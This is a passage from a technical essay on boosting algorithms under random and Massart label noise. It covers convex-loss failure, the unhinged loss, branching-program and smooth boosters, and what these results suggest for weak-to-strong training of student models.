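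Their evidence is an algorithm called ModaBoost. Like other boosting algorithms, it reweights the examples, calls a weak learner and chooses the vote that minimises a convex loss. In each round, however, it may apply the new term to only part of the input space. If that part is always the whole space, ModaBoost builds a linear vote and fails on the four examples, as the theorem predicts. If it is one leaf of a decision tree, ModaBoost builds a tree, which succeeds in a single round. It also succeeds with nearest-neighbour classifiers. Mansour and colleagues tested four losses at several noise rates. In every case, the trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers found the best possible prediction, while the linear votes fell to 50 per cent accuracy once γ was small enough. With more noise, this tended to happen at larger values of γ.

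A tree resists random noise because it sets each leaf's prediction separately. If 70 per cent of the examples in a leaf are truly positive, 10 per cent noise lowers the observed share to 66 per cent. Noise moves the share towards one half but never across it, so the leaf still predicts the true majority class. The tree can therefore limit its confidence on the large-margin example without misclassifying the penalisers.

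None of this contradicts the theorem, and Long and Servedio had given a similar explanation. They noted that their data force a linear vote to choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses, while an unrestricted function could give every error the same small loss by being equally unconfident everywhere. In the example above, such a function gives a vote of 1.10 on all four examples. They used this point to reconcile their theorem with earlier proofs that AdaBoost approaches the best possible classifier as data grow, since those proofs assume that the weighted votes can come close to any function. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, also proved that with an unrestricted class of functions, the usual convex losses give the same classifier with and without random noise. Mansour and colleagues' contribution is to show that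 the same boosting procedure can fail or succeed depending only on the kind of model it builds.

Their positive result on the four examples is less impressive than it sounds, because all four have positive labels and the tree needs only a constant prediction at its root, with no splits. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that a linear classifier also avoids the failure if it has a bias term, a constant added to the vote. Adding a mirror image of each example, at −x with a negative label, removes this exception. By symmetry the best bias is then zero, so the linear vote fails as before. A tree would still need only one split, on whether x₁ is positive.

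The 21-feature data would be a harder test. The penalisers can take 194,040 forms, and a dataset has only 2,000 penalisers, so nearly every form in it appears only once, with a label that may be wrong. A nearest-neighbour rule or a deep tree that gives each form its own prediction cannot average out the noise. Mansour and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner trains on the entire domain, and they make no claims about new examples. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe the general trade-off, which is that a rich class of functions restores robustness but needs more data. Dietterich's experiments show the same problem in practice, because AdaBoost lost to bagging at 5 per cent noise even with full decision trees as base classifiers.

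Richer models also weaken the guarantee on training time. In Mansour and colleagues' theorem, the number of rounds grows roughly as 1/(ε²γ²) for linear votes, where ε is the share of training examples that may remain below the target margin and γ is the weak learner's edge. For trees, it grows exponentially in that quantity. Long and Servedio mention two other ways to avoid the failure. Boosters that build branching programs, a relative of decision trees, provably learn these data despite the noise. Their theorem also does not apply to boosters with non-convex penalties, such as BrownBoost.

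Mansour and colleagues are right that the theorem's title omits a condition. It would be more accurate to say that random noise can defeat every convex potential booster that takes a linear vote over too limited a set of base classifiers. They accept this narrower claim, writing that linear classifiers and convex losses are not a reasonable combination when the data may be corrupted.

### A convex loss that resists random noise

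The theorem requires the penalty to tend to zero as the margin grows, and therefore never to be negative. Van Rooyen and colleagues dropped this requirement and proposed the "unhinged" loss, φ(z) = 1 − z, where z is the margin. It is a straight line, so a confident correct vote earns a reward as large as the penalty for an equally confident mistake. Flipping a label with probability η changes the expected loss to

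(1 − η)(1 − z) + η(1 + z) = 1 − (1 − 2η)z.

At 10 per cent noise the expected loss is 1 − 0.8z. This line is less steep than the noise-free 1 − z, but it ranks every pair of classifiers the same way, so the minimum stays in the same place. This works because φ(z) + φ(−z) is constant. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, apart from rescaling and shifting, no other convex loss has this property. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) adapts the idea to neural networks.

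The learner has to limit the size of its weights, or the loss would fall indefinitely. With a limit on their Euclidean length, the best weights point in the direction of the average of yx over the training set. When the classes are equally common, this is the direction of the difference between their centres. On the four examples with γ = 0.05, the average is (0.2875, 0.0375). Weights in this direction give each penaliser a small positive vote, so all four examples are classified correctly. Noise multiplies the average by 0.8, which doesn't change its direction.

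Van Rooyen and colleagues compared the unhinged loss with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), which is the standard loss of support vector machines. They used 800 noisy examples drawn from a version of the four-example data with γ = ½. The hinge loss led to an average error of 15 per cent at 10 per cent noise and 42 per cent at 40 per cent noise, while the unhinged loss made no errors at either rate. Results on real data were more mixed. On one dataset with clean labels, the unhinged loss had an error of 19 per cent, against 5 per cent for the hinge loss. As noise rose, the unhinged loss stayed at 19 per cent, while the hinge loss reached 15 per cent at 10 per cent noise and 21 per cent at 20 per cent noise.

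Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, showed how inaccurate the unhinged loss can be even with clean labels. Their example again has only positive labels, with a quarter of the data at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ). The weights (1, 0) classify every point correctly. But with γ = 0.05, the average of the data is about (0.29, 0.20), and using it as the weights gives a vote of −0.006 at (γ, −2γ). The unhinged loss therefore has an error of 50 per cent before any noise is added. This is consistent with Van Rooyen and colleagues' guarantee, which is only that noise makes the result no worse.

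Boosting does not work with the unhinged loss either. The loss has the same slope at every margin, so every example keeps the same weight in every round, and the weak learner can keep returning the same classifier. This prevents mislabelled examples from gaining weight, but it also prevents boosting from emphasising the correctly labelled examples it misclassifies, which it needs to do to improve.

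Long and Servedio acknowledge that minimising the unhinged loss often gives reasonable accuracy on natural data. It may also be closer to common practice than it seems, because van Rooyen and colleagues proved that a strong enough L2 penalty, which penalises the squared length of the weight vector, brings the solution for essentially any smooth convex potential close to the unhinged one. The penalty keeps all votes near zero, where a smooth curve is almost a straight line. Strong L2 regularisation therefore gives robustness to random noise, but with the same risk of inaccuracy as the unhinged loss.

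### What this predicts for a student model

Long and Servedio did not have pretrained models in mind, so applying their theorem to weak-to-strong training is an inference. Using random noise to represent a weak supervisor is easier to justify. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen and colleagues defended such noise as a first approximation to error-prone human annotators.

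The theorem applies most directly to a student that is a linear classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network. The classifier takes a weighted vote over the network's fixed features, and training usually minimises the logistic loss. Suppose the features give a strong signal on easy questions and a faint one on hard questions. If the supervisor sometimes mislabels easy questions at random, the student can reduce its loss by being less confident on such questions, and may do so by shrinking the weights that the hard questions depend on. The student could then make errors on the hard questions, including those that the supervisor labelled correctly.

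A student whose entire network is trained has more freedom. Under 10 per cent random label noise, the logistic loss is lowest when the student is 90 per cent confident in the correct answer to every question, easy or hard, and a flexible model can come close to that. Random errors should therefore do more harm to students that are too restricted to do so. One could test this by flipping a fixed share of correct labels at random, training both kinds of student on them, and comparing how much accuracy each loses on hard questions.

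However, the theorem is about the worst case, and some features of ordinary training make that case less likely. Gradient descent from small weights and training with a strong L2 penalty both begin near the unhinged solution, so a linear student that trains briefly may never reach the bad minimum. A large, flexible student carries a different risk, since it can memorise individual wrong labels if it trains for long enough.

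## The noise rate as a limit on boosting

Long and Servedio's theorem covers boosters that take a linear vote, and they noted that it does not apply to boosters built on branching programs. In *Boosting in the presence of noise*, Kalai and Servedio (2005) had already given a branching-program booster whose error against the true labels, under random classification noise, comes as close as desired to the noise rate η. They also proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient booster of the usual kind can do better in general.

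A classifier whose error equals the noise rate η is exactly as accurate as the labels it learned from. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, both the classifier and the labeller are right 80 per cent of the time. In weak-to-strong training, this would be a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero.

### Why boosters balance the classes

A weak learner with an edge of 0.1 only has to be right on 60 per cent of the examples, by weight. If 80 per cent of the weight is on positive examples, it can return the rule "always positive" and meet its guarantee, although this rule gives the booster no information. To be sure of an informative classifier, the booster has to give the positive and negative examples roughly equal weight, so that a constant rule is right only about half the time. Kalai and Servedio observe that all known boosters reweight the data in this way when the weak learner returns a constant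 rule. This is easy with clean labels, because they identify the positive examples. Both of their results depend on how well a booster can balance the classes when some labels are wrong.

### The branching-program booster

Their algorithm modifies an earlier one by Mansour and McAllester that builds a branching program, which is like a decision tree except that separate branches can rejoin. Each internal node holds a classifier from the weak learner, and an example goes left or right depending on that classifier's output until it reaches a leaf. The leaf predicts the majority class of the examples that arrive there.

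The booster tracks its progress with a quantity called uncertainty. A leaf in which a share p of the examples are positive has uncertainty 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 for an even mixture and 0 for a pure leaf. The total is an average over the leaves, weighted by how many examples reach each one, and the program's error is never more than half of it. Starting from a single leaf that holds all the examples, the booster repeats three steps:

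1. Balance. In each leaf, reweight the examples so that the two classes carry equal weight.
2. Split. Run the weak learner on every balanced leaf. Each resulting classifier would divide its leaf in two, and the booster makes the one division that lowers the total uncertainty most.
3. Merge. Join the two leaves whose union raises the uncertainty least, and keep joining leaves as long as the merges together undo less than half of what the last split gained.

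On a balanced leaf, a classifier with edge γ multiplies the leaf's uncertainty by at most √(1 − 4γ²), so an edge of 0.1 guarantees a fall of about 2 per cent. If the program has many leaves, a 2 per cent fall in one hardly affects the total, and without merging the tree may need a number of nodes exponential in 1/γ. Merging limits the number of leaves and adds little uncertainty, because a program with many leaves always has two with similar proportions of positive examples. The finished program is still large, because its size grows as 1/γ⁴, while the number of classifiers in AdaBoost's vote grows as 1/γ². At an edge of 0.1 these differ by a factor of a hundred, ignoring constants.

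Noisy labels obscure the true share of positive examples in a leaf, but the booster can recover it because random noise shifts the share predictably. If a share q of the labels in a leaf are positive and the noise rate is η, the true share is p = (q − η)/(1 − 2η). If η is unknown, the booster can try a range of values. Balancing is harder, because the booster has to equalise the true classes using only the noisy labels. Kalai and Servedio's procedure discards some of the negatively labelled examples and then flips some of the positive labels. The table follows 1,000 examples, of which 300 are truly positive, at a noise rate of 20 per cent.

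| Stage | Positives labelled positive | Positives labelled negative | Negatives labelled positive | Negatives labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 240 | 60 | 140 | 560 |
| After discarding 80% of negative labels | 240 | 12 | 140 | 112 |
| After flipping 34% of positive labels | 159 | 93 | 93 | 159 |

Discarding leaves 252 examples of each true class, but 56 per cent of the negative examples have wrong labels, compared with 5 per cent of the positive ones. Flipping makes the error rate 37 per cent in both classes. The data are now balanced, with random noise at a higher rate. The weak learner can still handle them, because Kalai and Servedio assume that it beats random guessing, measured against the true labels, at any noise rate below one half.

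Balancing raises the noise rate more as positive examples become rarer. If the original noise rate is 20 per cent, the new rate is 43 per cent when a quarter of the examples are positive and 48 per cent when 21 per cent are. When only 20 per cent are positive, the noise rate reaches 50 per cent and the labels carry no information. The booster therefore stops working on a leaf once the rarer class makes up little more than a fraction η of its examples. Predicting the majority class there gives an error of at most about η. The booster can make the combined contribution of the other leaves arbitrarily small, so the total error is η plus any chosen margin.

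Kalai and Servedio credit their positive result to the fact that an example's label plays only a small part in how this booster weights it. The classifiers' outputs for an example determine its path through the program, and its label matters only when the booster balances a leaf. In the table, a positive label makes an example five times as likely to survive the first stage. But every leaf starts again from the original data, so this advantage does not build up from round to round the way the weight of a mislabelled example does under AdaBoost.

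*Martingale Boosting* (Long and Servedio, 2008) reaches the same accuracy with a simpler design. At each stage, the booster sorts the examples into bins by the number of positive predictions they have received so far and trains a separate classifier for each bin. The count then follows a random walk that drifts upwards for positive examples and downwards for negative ones. After enough stages, most of an example's predictions are almost certainly correct. Here too, the booster uses labels only to balance each bin.

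### Why no black-box booster does better

Suppose that only 10 per cent of the examples are truly positive and that noise again flips 20 per cent of the labels. Of 1,000 examples, 100 are positive, and 80 of these keep their positive label. Another 180 positive labels come from the 900 negative examples. Only 80 of the 260 positively labelled examples, or about 31 per cent, are therefore positive. In general the proportion is

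p(1 − η) / (p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η),

which is below one half whenever p is below η. Among negatively labelled examples it is under 3 per cent.

Even if the booster discards every example labelled negative, 69 per cent of the remaining examples are truly negative, and no reweighting based on the labels can lower that share. The rule "always negative" therefore has an edge of at least about 0.19 on any such data. A weak learner with a smaller guaranteed edge can return this rule every time, in which case the booster never finds any of the positive examples.

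In this example, "always negative" has an error of 10 per cent, below the noise rate. To place the limit at the noise rate, Kalai and Servedio make the share of positive examples just smaller than η. Slightly less than half of the positive labels are then correct, so the constant rule keeps a small edge and the booster's final error is just below η.

A complete proof also has to rule out two ways around this argument. First, the booster might learn the target without any help from the weak learner. Kalai and Servedio prevent this by using pseudorandom functions as targets. These are quick to compute, but no efficient procedure can tell them apart from random labels, so what the booster learns about some examples doesn't help it with others. Such functions exist exactly when one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Second, the booster might read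 the target from the weak learner's code, which contains it. The proof rules this out by giving the booster only black-box access, which means it can choose what data to supply and use the classifiers that come back, but cannot read the code.

The booster could also repeat a few examples many times. If it puts half the weight on each of two examples and exactly one of them happens to be positive, the data are balanced. Kalai and Servedio's weak learner therefore memorises the majority label of any example that appears often and predicts "negative" for everything else. It returns the true rule only if its sample contains many different examples and nearly half of them are positive, and the booster cannot assemble such a sample.

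The limit has to rest on some computational assumption, because a booster with unlimited time could try every guess about which labels are wrong and run an ordinary booster on each corrected dataset. The data therefore contain the information needed to exceed the noise rate, but a black-box booster has no efficient way to extract it.

The theorem concerns boosters that must work with every weak learner, so it does not limit algorithms that exploit the structure of a particular problem. Kalai and Servedio mention one by Avrim Blum and colleagues for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. They also discuss a seemingly conflicting result by Aslam and Decatur, who show how to boost a weak learner to any accuracy if it requests only estimates of statistics about the labelled data. Such a learner can run on noisy labels. But Aslam and Decatur's result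 does not cover weak learners that also examine unlabelled examples, as Kalai and Servedio's unboostable learner must.

### Learners that must covary with the truth

A small change to the weak learner's guarantee removes the limit. Kalai and Servedio point out that the usual guarantee has odd consequences even with clean labels. Suppose the true rule is "x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all true" and the weak learner returns "x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all false". If all eight combinations are equally common, the rules differ on only two, so the returned rule is 75 per cent accurate. But it is negatively correlated with the true rule, because the two never give a positive answer together.

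They therefore define an "okay learner", which must return a classifier with error at most ½ − γ when the two classes are weighted equally, whatever their actual proportions. Equivalently, the covariance of the classifier h with the truth f must be at least 2γ times the variance of f. (With labels coded as 0 and 1, this covariance is the average of hf minus the product of the averages of h and f.) A constant classifier has zero covariance with the truth, so an okay learner cannot return one.

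Accuracy and covariance can rank rules in opposite orders. If 10 per cent of examples are positive, a rule that catches 60 per cent of the positives and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the negatives errs on 13 per cent of all examples. Always predicting "negative" is more accurate, with an error of 10 per cent. But when the classes count equally, the first rule's error is 25 per cent and the constant rule's is 50 per cent. At η = 0.2, random noise multiplies a rule's covariance with the labels by 1 − 2η = 0.6, which weakens the signal without changing its sign.

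The booster can run an okay learner on each leaf without the balancing step, which fails when positives are rare. Kalai and Servedio prove that the same branching-program method then reaches any accuracy under random noise, although the okay learner may take longer to run as a class becomes rarer. When labels are clean, balancing can turn an okay learner into a weak learner or the reverse. An okay learner still provides a weak learner under noise, but the lower bound rules out an efficient general method for turning a weak learner into an okay one. Since the labels are equally noisy in both cases, the limit at η comes from the ordinary weak learner's weaker guarantee.

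### Massart noise

To estimate the true share of positives in a leaf, Kalai and Servedio's booster relies on every label having the same chance of being wrong. In 2021, Diakonikolas and colleagues extended both the upper and the lower limit to Massart noise, where that chance can vary from label to label but never exceeds a bound η.

Their algorithm builds on smooth boosting, which caps the weight that any one example can receive. An example gets a weight of 1 if the current vote contradicts its label, and a weight of exp(−margin) if the vote agrees. The cap alone is not sufficient. Suppose the label of a certain input is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the vote for the correct label has reached v. Correctly labelled copies of that input now have weight e^(−v) and mislabelled copies have weight 1, so the noise rate in the weighted data is

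0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8e^(−v)).

The probability of a wrong label is 20 per cent at v = 0, about 40 per cent at v = 1 and 50 per cent at v = 1.39. Above v = 1.39, the wrong label is more common than the correct one, the data violate the Massart condition, and the weak learner's guarantee no longer holds.

The booster avoids this by withholding an input, whatever its label, once the vote on it is stronger than a threshold set slightly below that point. It then compares its predictions on the withheld examples with their labels. If they disagree more often than η plus a small allowance, the votes were too strong, so the booster weakens them and returns the examples to the training data. It stops when little weight remains in the training data. The number of rounds grows as log²(1/η)/γ², which is close to the best possible.

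This booster's classifier is guaranteed to disagree with the noisy labels at a rate of at most η plus a small amount. Wherever the classifier is wrong, the noisy label contradicts it with probability at least 1 − η, so its error against the true labels is at most about η/(1 − η). The table gives the error that each booster can approach when η is 20 per cent.

| Booster | Noise | What the learner guarantees | Error against the truth | Error against noisy labels |
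|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Servedio, weak learner | Random | Accuracy against the truth | 20% | 32% |
| Kalai and Servedio, okay learner | Random | Covariance with the truth | 0% | 20% |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | Massart | Accuracy against the noisy labels | At most 25% | 20% |

An error of 20 per cent against the noisy labels is the lowest possible in the second row, but not necessarily in the third. Under random noise, the lowest possible error is η, as *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) notes. Under Massart noise, it is the average noise rate, which may be far below η.

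Random noise is a special case of Massart noise, so the 2021 guarantee also implies near-perfect accuracy under random noise. This does not contradict Kalai and Servedio's lower bound, because a Massart weak learner must meet a stricter requirement than theirs. Suppose we take the earlier data, with 10 per cent positives and 20 per cent random noise, and discard 70 per cent of the negatively labelled examples. About 45 per cent of the remaining true negatives then have wrong labels, which is fewer than half, so the Massart condition still holds. But 260 of the 482 remaining labels are positive, so "always negative" disagrees with 54 per cent of them. A Massart weak learner that tolerates this much noise must return a better rule, whereas Kalai and Servedio's may return "always negative" because it is still accurate on the true labels.

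Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient black-box booster can get its error noticeably below η, even when hardly any labels are wrong. In their hard case with η at 20 per cent, about a fifth of the inputs are positive, all correctly labelled. A tiny, randomly chosen fraction of the negative inputs are mislabelled 20 per cent of the time, and the rest are always labelled correctly. To balance the classes, the booster would keep all the positively labelled examples and a quarter of the negatively labelled ones. For the few noisy inputs, this would reduce the weight of the correct label from 0.8 to 0.2, the same as that of the wrong label. The noise rate on those inputs would then be 50 per cent, and the weak learner's guarantee would no longer hold. The booster cannot remove the noisy inputs because it cannot tell them from true positives. It must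 therefore keep more of the negatives, so "always negative" still does better than chance.

If one input in 10,000 is noisy in this way, only one label in 50,000 is wrong. The booster's classifier still errs on about a fifth of the examples, so it is far less accurate than the labels it was trained on. With so few wrong labels, the two ways of measuring error give nearly the same result. The noise rate on the noisiest inputs limits the booster, however rare those inputs are.

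Efficient algorithms can learn halfspaces to any accuracy under random noise, but under Massart noise they face a similar limit, even if they are not black-box boosters. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below some constant fraction of η, even if the average noise is very small. The proof assumes that learning with errors, a cryptographic problem, has no subexponential-time solution. Research on efficient algorithms for Massart noise has therefore concentrated on reaching an error of η, as *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) notes. Like Long and Servedio's theorem, all of these lower bounds are about worst-case data.

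### Two predictions for weak-to-strong training

Both predictions are inferences from the theorems. The first is that a student can exceed its supervisor only if it knows something that the labels do not supply. In Kalai and Servedio's setting, a booster with an ordinary weak learner can only match the labeller's accuracy. To exceed it, the booster needs a learner whose hypotheses are guaranteed to correlate with the true labels. Pretraining may play that role, as Burns and colleagues hope, and could be why students in OpenAI's experiments outperformed their supervisors.

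The most direct evidence comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took 154 snapshots of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive points in pretraining. On each, they trained a linear classifier to judge which responses are more helpful or harmless, using labels from a model with about a billion parameters. Classifiers trained on the earliest snapshots, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform the model that supplied their labels. Those trained on later snapshots did, though the gains eventually levelled off.

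This fits the prediction, but a network that has barely begun pretraining would probably do badly with correct labels too. In Yao and colleagues' mathematical model, a student that starts from random weights learns essentially nothing even from perfect labels. The snapshots therefore show that pretraining matters for the task, but they are weaker evidence that pretraining is what lets a student overcome wrong labels.

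Other work is more specific about what the student might contribute. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a teacher with 70 per cent accuracy could raise a student from 60 to 75 per cent, and explores knowledge that the two do not share as a possible explanation. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a model in which the teacher's labels convey an easy feature of the task, while the student already has a hard feature from pretraining that the teacher never learned. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise treats the labels as eliciting a feature that the student has already learned.

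The extra knowledge can also come from the student's architecture and training, rather than pretraining, because these favour some functions over others. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study a teacher and student that are random feature networks differing only in width. For certain smooth targets, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to about a quarter. The halfspace results under random noise are similar, since the learner knows that the target is a halfspace and the labels do not contain that information. The prediction is therefore only that the student needs some source of information besides the labels. For language models, pretraining is the obvious candidate.

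The second prediction is that behaviours rarer than the supervisor's error rate are the hardest to teach. If 1 per cent of a model's outputs are harmful and a supervisor labels all outputs with 5 per cent random error, the supervisor flags 5.9 per cent of them, and only 16 per cent of those are harmful. A student that never flags anything would be right 99 per cent of the time, compared with the supervisor's 95 per cent, without having learned to recognise harm.

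PGR would hide this failure if it were based on accuracy. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, the student that never flags anything has a PGR of 0.8. If the harmful and harmless classes counted equally, as in the definition of an okay learner, the student would score 50 per cent and the supervisor 95 per cent, for a PGR of −9. Experiments on rare behaviours therefore need a measure that weights the rare class separately.

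Rarity makes teaching harder but not impossible. A flagged output in this example is still 16 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, and a student whose features already separate harmful outputs from harmless ones could use that signal, much as an okay learner does. Pretraining should therefore matter most for the rarest behaviours. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies a related problem in which a group of inputs is rare, rather than a label. It analyses how the teacher's and student's errors depend on the group's share of the teacher's labelled data and of the student's unlabelled data.

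A second label would also help, provided it came from a supervisor whose errors were independent of the first's. In the same example, 78 per cent of the outputs flagged by both supervisors would be harmful, which is enough to balance the classes.

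## Boosters that limit the weight of suspect examples

Diakonikolas and colleagues based their booster for Massart noise on an older idea, capping the weight of any one example so that an example the vote keeps misclassifying stops gaining weight. Yoav Freund's BrownBoost and RobustBoost go further by lowering the weight of such an example. Both designs aim to keep wrong labels from dominating training the way they do under AdaBoost.

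### Capping the weights

In *MadaBoost*, Watanabe and Domingo change one line of AdaBoost so that an example's weight rises and falls as before but never exceeds its starting value. This cap helps MadaBoost resist noise. It also lets the booster work on a stream of fresh examples, using each weight as the probability of keeping an example. AdaBoost's weights cannot serve as probabilities in this way because they have no upper limit.

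Servedio (2003), in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, turned the cap into a guarantee. His algorithm, SmoothBoost, takes a target error κ, the weak learner's edge γ and a target margin θ, which he sets to γ/(2 + γ). Each of the m examples has a score N, which starts at 0, and a raw weight M, which starts at 1. In each round t:

1. The weak learner receives the examples with weights Dₜ(j) = Mₜ(j)/ΣMₜ and returns a classifier hₜ with values between −1 and 1.
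2. The score becomes Nₜ(j) = Nₜ₋₁(j) + yⱼhₜ(xⱼ) − θ, so it rises when the classifier is right by more than θ.
3. The raw weight becomes Mₜ₊₁(j) = 1 if Nₜ(j) is negative, and (1 − γ)^(Nₜ(j)/2) otherwise.

The algorithm stops when the raw weights add up to less than κm. Its final classifier is the sign of the unweighted average of all the hₜ. With an edge of 0.1, an example with a score of 10 has a raw weight of 0.59, and one with a score of 50 has a raw weight of 0.07.

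The stopping rule limits the weight of every example. No raw weight exceeds 1, and the total is at least κm while the algorithm runs, so no example holds more than 1/(κm) of the total weight. The rule also guarantees accuracy on the training set. An example with a final margin of θ or less has a raw weight of 1, so fewer than κm such examples remain when the algorithm stops.

Servedio gives the example of a weak learner that works as long as no more than 10 per cent of its data is corrupted, and a sample in which 1 per cent is corrupted. With κ = 0.1, each example can hold at most 10/m of the weight, so the 0.01m corrupted examples together hold at most 10 per cent, and the weak learner succeeds in every round. AdaBoost would give the corrupted examples half the weight after a single round with a perfect classifier.

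In general, a corrupted share η of the sample can hold at most η/κ of the weight. At the 20 per cent noise of Dietterich's hardest test, κ = 0.1 would give a limit of 200 per cent, so the cap would have no effect. Keeping the wrong labels below half of the weight would take a κ above 0.4, and the final classifier could then disagree with 40 per cent of the training labels. The cap is useful only when wrong labels are rare compared with the error rate the user will accept.

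### Malicious noise and the cost of smoothness

Servedio's main application is learning a halfspace under malicious noise, where an adversary may replace both an example and its label. In the simplest version, the weak learner takes its coefficients from the average of yx, as a learner with the unhinged loss does. A corrupted example can pull this average in the wrong direction up to 1/(4γ) times as strongly as a correct example near the boundary pulls it in the right direction. The weak learner still achieves its edge γ if corrupted examples carry at most a fraction γ of the weight on the examples.

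To reach a final error of ε, Servedio sets κ to ε/4, so the corrupted share of the sample must be at most εγ/4. Because a sample can contain more corrupted examples than the noise rate predicts, he proves that the algorithm tolerates a lower malicious noise rate, εγ/8. For an error of 10 per cent and an edge of 0.1, this rate is one example in 800. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee the same error if the rate is above about one in eleven.

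Servedio shows that no booster can have a cap 64 times lower, because it could then learn a simple problem with two candidate rules at a malicious noise rate of 2ε, which Kearns and Li proved impossible. The noise tolerance he proves also matches the best bounds he could derive for the Perceptron and Winnow, two classic algorithms for learning halfspaces.

Smooth boosting takes more rounds than AdaBoost. SmoothBoost may need up to 2/(κγ²√(1 − γ)) rounds, or 2,108 when κ and γ are both 0.1, while AdaBoost is guaranteed to reach the same training error within 116. Watanabe and Domingo proved a similar dependence on the target error for MadaBoost, but only for a variant with smaller steps and only if the weak learner's edge never increases between rounds.

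It took longer to settle how many examples smooth boosters need. To produce an accurate classifier, existing smooth boosters need about 1/γ² times as many examples as the weak learner, where γ is the weak learner's edge. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) prove in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting* that this factor is unavoidable, up to logarithmic terms, if the weak learner's guarantee covers only smooth weightings. If the guarantee covers every weighting, a factor of about 1/γ is enough. At an edge of 0.01, the factors are about 10,000 and 100.

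This is less of a reason to prefer AdaBoost than it seems. The only known way to achieve the smaller factor is too slow to use, and the efficient boosters that need a weak learner to work on every weighting also multiply the data required by about 1/γ². A smooth booster also needs its weak learner to work only on smooth weightings, and for some classes of rules the only known weak learners are limited to those weightings.

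### Why MadaBoost still fails

Long and Servedio's theorem covers MadaBoost's penalty, which is 1 − z for a negative margin z and e^(−z) for a positive one. MadaBoost's cap on example weights prevents mislabeled examples from gaining weight, but the correctly labeled examples around them can still lose weight.

When a training set consists of ten copies of one example, one of them with a flipped label, MadaBoost gives the flipped copy a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of e^(−v), where v is the vote for the correct label. The total penalty is 9e^(−v) + 1 + v, which is lowest at v = ln 9, or about 2.2. Each correct copy then has a weight of 1/9, so the flipped copy holds half of the total weight, as it would under AdaBoost. SmoothBoost's bound would prevent this only if κ were above 0.2, twice the noise rate.

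The cap reduces the damage. On Long and Servedio's four examples at 10 per cent noise, minimising MadaBoost's penalty gives the wrong classifier when their parameter γ is below about 0.037, which is half the threshold for the exponential loss. Mansour and colleagues' objection also applies, because the failure requires a linear vote, so a booster that builds trees can avoid it.

Watanabe and Domingo nevertheless proved that MadaBoost is robust to random classification noise, but their proof concerns a different way of running it. The weak learner, of the kind Aslam and Decatur studied, uses only estimates of statistics, such as the share of examples that are positive and have a certain feature. The booster can correct those estimates for random noise. Watanabe and Domingo show that the statistics of MadaBoost's reweighted data can be calculated from statistics of the original data. Their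 guarantee does not cover running MadaBoost directly on noisy labels.

### Giving up on an example

BrownBoost is based on an earlier algorithm by Freund, boost-by-majority, which fixes the number of rounds in advance and gives every classifier one vote. Boost-by-majority weights each example by the probability that the next vote will decide whether the final majority is right, assuming that each remaining classifier labels the example correctly with probability ½ + γ, independently of the others. The table gives this probability for γ = 0.1.

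| Rounds left | 4 votes ahead | Level | 2 votes behind | 8 votes behind | 12 votes behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 |

With 51 rounds left, the algorithm concentrates on examples that are well behind, as AdaBoost would. With 11 left, an example that is 12 votes behind cannot recover, so it gets no weight. The weight is the slope of a potential function. Because this potential flattens out for very negative margins, it is non-convex, and Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to it.

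Boost-by-majority is hard to use because nobody knows the edge or the right number of rounds beforehand. In *An Adaptive Version of the Boost by Majority Algorithm*, Freund (2001) removed the need to know either by making each round's contribution infinitesimally small. The vote on an example then behaves like a particle in Brownian motion, so the algorithm is called BrownBoost. A continuous quantity called time replaces the count of rounds, and an accurate classifier uses more of it than a poor one.

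McDonald, Hand and Eckley, in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Boosting Algorithms on Real Data Sets*, give BrownBoost's weight for an example with margin r as exp(−(r + s)²/c), where s is the time remaining and c the total time. The weight is greatest at r = −s, so the heaviest weights move from badly misclassified examples to borderline ones as time runs out. The user chooses a target error ε, which determines c through ε = 1 − erf(√c), where erf is the error function. A target of 10 per cent gives c ≈ 1.35. With one unit of time left, an example at margin −2 has the same weight as one at margin 0. At the end, the example at margin −2 has about a twentieth of the weight of the one at margin 0, whereas AdaBoost would give it 7.4 times the weight. As the target error approaches zero, c grows without limit and BrownBoost becomes AdaBoost.

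*A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) introduces RobustBoost, which aims for a margin of at least θ on most examples, not just a correct vote. In every round, it shrinks the existing votes slightly so that the margins don't grow just because the votes get larger. It also keeps a time variable that runs from 0 to 1, and in each round it chooses the new classifier's vote and the step forward in time together, so that the average potential over the training set stays constant.

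Every example starts with a potential equal to the target error, ε. At the end, the potential is close to 1 for examples that miss the target margin and close to 0 for the rest. The average potential does not change, so a fraction of about ε of the examples must miss the target. If every available vote misses it on a larger fraction, the clock cannot reach 1.

### The experiments of 2009 and 2014

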